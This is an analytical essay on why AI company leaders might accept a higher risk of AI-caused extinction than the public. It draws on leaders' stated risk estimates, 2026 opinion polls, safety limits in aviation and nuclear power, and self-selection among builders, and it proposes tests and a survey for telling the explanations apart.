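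Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that people survive, and that this outcome is worth 0.5 to the average person and 3 to the modest-prize builder. The average person should then refuse even with no risk of extinction. The highest extinction risk the builder should accept rises from 33% to 53%.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave the centralization of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even with practical safeguards in place. Their definition of catastrophe included worldwide democratic collapse and lasting authoritarian rule. Across all the risks in the study, they considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility for prevention on developers and governments.

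Fear of living under a rival's rule can also make a builder reckless, even when the rival's technology is safe. If a perfectly safe rival would otherwise win, the modest-prize builder accepts up to a 27% risk of extinction when losing the race still brings a life worth 1.1, the same as the average person's. When losing means a life worth 0.5 under the rival's control, the builder accepts up to a 67% risk.

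One possible safeguard is an AI that refuses illegal orders, including its owner's. Weil suggests that something like this may be needed to restrain governments, since lawsuits have little influence on officials. A selfish builder has much less reason to pay for that safeguard than for obedience.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 30%, and research on obedience cuts it to 10% but creates a 20% chance of rule by a few owners. With the same values as before, the expected value of building rises from 1.05 to 1.65 present lives for the modest-prize builder, and from 0.77 to 0.87 for the average person. The research helps both, but the average person would still be better off if nobody built the AI.

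## What builders and the public say about acceptable risk

The heads of AI companies often say how likely they think a catastrophe is. They almost never say how likely it would have to be before they stopped, and the payoff asymmetry argument makes a prediction only about that threshold. A builder who puts the chance at 25% and carries on may have a very high threshold, but could also be continuing for several other reasons.

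### What builders think the risk is

Many of the best-known estimates appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026). The table also includes statements by Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis from public interviews, and one by Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, from Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

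| Person | Year | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Sam Altman | 2015 | "Probably most likely" | The end of the world |
| Sam Altman | 2023 | Did not expect it | Extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
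| Elon Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | The end of humanity |
| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | Above zero, no figure | Catastrophe from AI |
| Lila Ibrahim | 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction |

Only some of these figures are about extinction. Amodei's 25% covers disasters that most people might survive, so the p he would use in the break-even formula could be much lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes a range of roughly 10–25% to Altman, Amodei and Musk together, but neither of Altman's statements in the table contains a number.

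Even so, Musk and Amodei seem more worried than most people who estimate this risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

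### What builders say they would accept

Musk has come closest to naming an acceptable risk in public. In March 2024, after putting the risk at 10–20%, he said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. If he meant this literally, and if the alternative was that nobody built advanced AI, his threshold is at least 20%. Success is then worth at least 1.25 present lives to him by the break-even formula, which is more than the average person's 1.1 but less than the modest-prize builder's 1.5.

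By June 2025 he was describing a different choice. He said AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if it turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." A spectator would also be alive to see it, so that remark doesn't explain why he builds, though some people take it as proof of an extreme appetite for risk. His belief that AI is coming anyway explains more, and someone who holds it could go ahead even with a low threshold for acceptable risk.

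The most direct statement of a risk threshold is hearsay. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns against the AI race, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025 that an unnamed co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies had weighed a 20% chance that everybody dies against an 80% chance of utopia. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), the co-founder said he would "clearly accelerate".

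Harris's wording leaves it unclear whether he heard this himself. The host, Steven Bartlett, said a friend had told him almost the same thing about the founder of perhaps the biggest AI company. Both men may have been describing the same conversation, so Bartlett's account may not be independent confirmation.

If the story is true, it is better evidence than any of the public estimates, because the question fixes p at 20% and leaves out rivals. The answer therefore depends only on what the co-founder wants. But the story wouldn't establish an asymmetry. Utopia is presumably for everyone, and Harris says some of these people expect success to let them live forever. On Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives, an ordinary person would also accept 20%, even after discounting the future at 3% a year. To show an asymmetry, someone would have to ask the public the same question and get a different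 answer.

Bartlett also described a billionaire friend who thinks that even a 5% chance of the worst outcomes is reason enough to stop. This friend said that some people running AI companies privately put the chance much higher but feel trapped in a race. As far as outsiders can know what builders say privately, not all of them seem eager to take the risk.

### The November 2026 proposal

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

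The proposal doesn't include a probability, so it leaves open the important question of how much risk would remain once a company's safeguards counted as "adequate". Even the large-prize builder, who accepts a 90% risk of extinction, would refuse to build if extinction were certain.

It also limits capability rather than danger. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay under such a limit while its models became more dangerous.

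The proposal is some evidence that the builder behind it feels forced to race, since a builder who simply liked the gamble would have no reason to want joint limits. But a builder gives up little by proposing limits, especially a few months after public opinion has turned.

### The reaction of September 2026

Public opinion shifted in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such estimates. People in the field already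 knew this, and some critics suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing before its share offering.

Public First polled Americans online for Politico on September 13–15 and found that 78% saw at least some risk that AI destroys humanity. That included 17% who thought it almost certain and 46% who thought the risk large or moderate. These details come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) and deserve some caution because Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, but the overall result matches The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

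In the same poll, 43% said they would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. Asked about more advanced systems, 48% favoured pausing work and 31% wanted to continue.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults in a national sample were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30% said US companies should stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said companies should slow down. Most (86%) supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if development took longer. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

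### How much risk the public would accept

No large representative survey appears to have asked people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. The closest is *Quick polls on AGI doom*, where the median answer from a handful of forum readers was 1%. Twelve readers also estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The sample is tiny, but these readers seem to think the risk is well above what anyone should accept.

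The public evidently tolerates some risk, but the bigger polls give only a rough idea of how much, and we can't derive a percentage from them. In the Public First poll, 78% saw some risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 30% saw a risk but did not ask for a pause. At least 43% of Quinnipiac's sample were concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

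In the waiting models, "slow down" is also close to the best choice for a selfish person with no lead to lose. Much of the disagreement between builders and the public may be about speed, which the simplest break-even formula can't represent because it allows only building or never building.

Poll results depend heavily on how questions are worded. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that 82% think companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they meet a condition. The poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10–11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, according to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Respondents had to agree or disagree with each statement, which tends to inflate agreement, and an off switch sounds as if it has no downside. The same institute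 found that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

Many people who expect AI to cause human extinction don't seem to dwell on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not rank AI that high. Some may feel they can't do anything about it, and some may have given the pollster an answer they didn't firmly believe.

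Politics affects the answers too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A difference in how much the two groups learned about the technology seems unlikely to explain this.

### Limits for bridges, aircraft and reactors

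Other industries' safety standards are thousands of times stricter than any that AI builders discuss. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives the example of bridges, which engineers generally design so that the chance of a serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Amodei's 25% is 25,000 times that limit.

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect any single kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the usual rule of thumb, an aircraft has about a hundred such possible failures, so a ten-hour flight carries a risk of about one in a million. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, which came to about 5 in 10 million a year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 20,000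 times the added risk allowed by the nuclear goal.

But these limits are stricter than break-even probabilities. Most passengers would still board a plane ten times more dangerous than today's, because flying would still be worth it. Regulators demand more safety than that because manufacturers can supply it at a reasonable price. Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. For drugs this is too strong, since leukaemia patients accept bone marrow transplants that can kill one in ten of them or more. They accept the risk because the disease would otherwise kill them and the decision is theirs.

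In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern risk limits to Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. His factor is rough because he had death rates for only a handful of activities. If it held for AI, someone who would volunteer for a 9% risk would tolerate only about a 1 in 11,000 risk when someone else imposed it. AI builders choose their risk and the public doesn't, so their tolerances could differ enormously even if both gained equally from success.

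AI has no agreed limit on risk to compare with Starr's. Companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% both for asking the public or regulators what level of risk is acceptable and for explaining why its risk tolerance differs from other industries'.

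### Why someone would build at 20%

Builders who state a 20% risk and build anyway may have a high private threshold for acceptable risk, but they may also believe the risk is lower than the number they give in public. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that some executives repeat the arguments for catastrophe without really expecting it. Its main evidence is Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, to which he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in the remark, and doubt that anyone picturing their friends dead would talk that way.

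They may be right about Altman, but a calm manner is weak evidence of disbelief or recklessness, since most voters who expect extinction are apparently calm about it too.

Some people's suspicion that builders exaggerate the risk to make their products sound powerful fits poorly with how builders' statements have changed. Altman became more optimistic in public as OpenAI grew, and the heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played down the danger. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. His low estimate of the risk is enough to explain why he builds AI, without a theory about how much risk he would accept.

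A builder may instead think that their own company makes everyone safer. Suppose Amodei believed that the risk was 25% with Anthropic in the race and 27% without it. He should then build even if success paid him nothing extra, because building would raise everyone's chance of survival, including his own, from 73% to 75%. Outsiders are unlikely to accept such a belief on a builder's word. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

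Competition gives a selfish builder a similar reason, as the models of rivalry showed. *Making Sense of the Death Race* accepts that this contains "a grain of truth", particularly for an employee whose departure would change little. But it notes that people at AI companies now cite China, though they gave a different reason when OpenAI began. It also argues that anyone who sincerely thought both a race and a Chinese victory would be terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Altman and Brockman's proposal, made nearly eleven years after OpenAI's founding, partly meets that test.

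Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habit and wishful thinking. Inventors have often harmed themselves with their own work:

- Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded.
- Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the leaded fuel he insisted was safe.
- Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy and made himself ill with mercury.
- Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, produced arguments against the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and died of colon cancer.

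Fisher is the weakest case. If smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers, as reported, the chance that smoking caused Fisher's colon cancer is about 28%. The list also leaves out all the inventors who came to no harm. Still, it is awkward for the payoff asymmetry argument, because none of these men needed a prize worth ten lives to take the risk. Most of them underestimated the danger, and a builder who does the same will go ahead even with an ordinary threshold for acceptable risk.

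The paper's example of habit comes from anaesthesia. From the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades. Then simple monitoring standards cut it about a hundredfold. Anaesthetists had studied the problem extensively but had grown used to a death rate that looked good by medical standards. Unlike an AI builder, though, they didn't share the danger their patients faced, so the example can't show whether they tolerated the deaths out of habit or out of indifference to other people's risk.

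A few people don't regard extinction by AI as much of a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Harris thinks some builders take comfort in a more selfish thought, that they would be proud to have created humanity's successor. If that pride made extinction worth 0.2 present lives instead of zero, the modest-prize builder's threshold would rise only from 33% to 38%.

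### Who ends up building

AI builders are self-selected. People who think the risk is higher than they would accept will not found an AI company, or will leave one, so those who remain tend to have low estimates of the risk, a high tolerance for it, or both.

Suppose the true risk is 30%, and equal numbers of would-be founders estimate it at 10%, 30% and 50%. Suppose also that, whatever their estimate, a third of them would accept a risk of up to 9%, a third up to 33% and a third up to 90%. If people build only when their estimate is below their threshold, five in nine build. Their average estimate is 26%, slightly below the true risk, and their average threshold is 67%, compared with 44% for the whole group.

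In this example, the most tolerant builders estimate the risk correctly on average, because they would build whatever their estimate. Those who would accept a risk of only 33% are building because they underestimate the danger, with estimates that average 20%. A builder who sounds cautious may therefore be underestimating the risk. One who gives a high estimate and keeps building probably has a high threshold, unless the reason is pressure from rivals or a belief in their own company's safety.

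*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes selection of this kind at the start of the industry. In 2015 some people already thought that controlling a superintelligence might be very hard, and none of them founded OpenAI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity could explain some low estimates among engineers, but not among the founders, most of whom had seen the arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares know this from talking to many of them.

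If low risk estimates were the main reason some people end up running AI companies, those people should sound less worried than the rest of the field. Musk and Amodei sound more worried. One likely reason is that people who expected AI to become extremely powerful, long before most researchers did, had grounds both to fear it and to start companies. A high threshold for acceptable risk, competition and faith in their own company would then better explain why those two build AI.

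Employees also self-select. Coxon left, while Hubinger stayed despite a risk estimate above 10%. Resignations like Coxon's leave behind a staff that is, on average, less worried or more willing to take the risk.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different behaviour in realistic situations. In every row of the table except the third, the builder is assumed to care mostly about themself.

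| Why the builder goes ahead | Rivals offer a joint pause that inspectors can verify | Strong new evidence doubles the estimated risk | A safer rival takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Declines | Carries on, unless the risk now exceeds the threshold | Keeps racing |
| Low estimate | Declines as unnecessary | Stops once the risk exceeds an ordinary threshold | Keeps racing |
| Belief that their own company lowers the risk | Accepts | Carries on only if rivals are still more dangerous | Steps aside or helps |
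| Competition | Accepts | Carries on if rivals do | Keeps racing |
| Habit and wishful thinking | Agrees in principle, then objects to the terms | Disputes the evidence | Disputes that the rival is safer |

The joint pause is the most useful of the three tests because it distinguishes builders who want to race from those who feel they have to. Hassabis and Amodei have spoken favourably of a joint pause, and Altman has now proposed something milder. Nobody has yet offered them a verifiable agreement to sign.

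New evidence is harder to interpret, since a builder can always say that it didn't change their estimate of the risk much. Builders could help by writing down beforehand what estimate would make them stop, and which test results or accidents would raise their estimate to that level. If a builder later changed that threshold, the change would reveal a good deal about their motives.

A survey could measure the asymmetry more directly. Researchers could ask several hundred people at AI companies and a random sample of the public the co-founder's question, which sets a 20% chance that everyone dies against an 80% chance of utopia, and then vary the odds. Anonymity would remove some of the pressure to sound responsible. Telling half the respondents that a rival will build anyway would show how much of any difference between the groups comes from competition. Some people would refuse to answer,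 as Häggström expects, so researchers could also compare whether the public refuses far more often than the builders.
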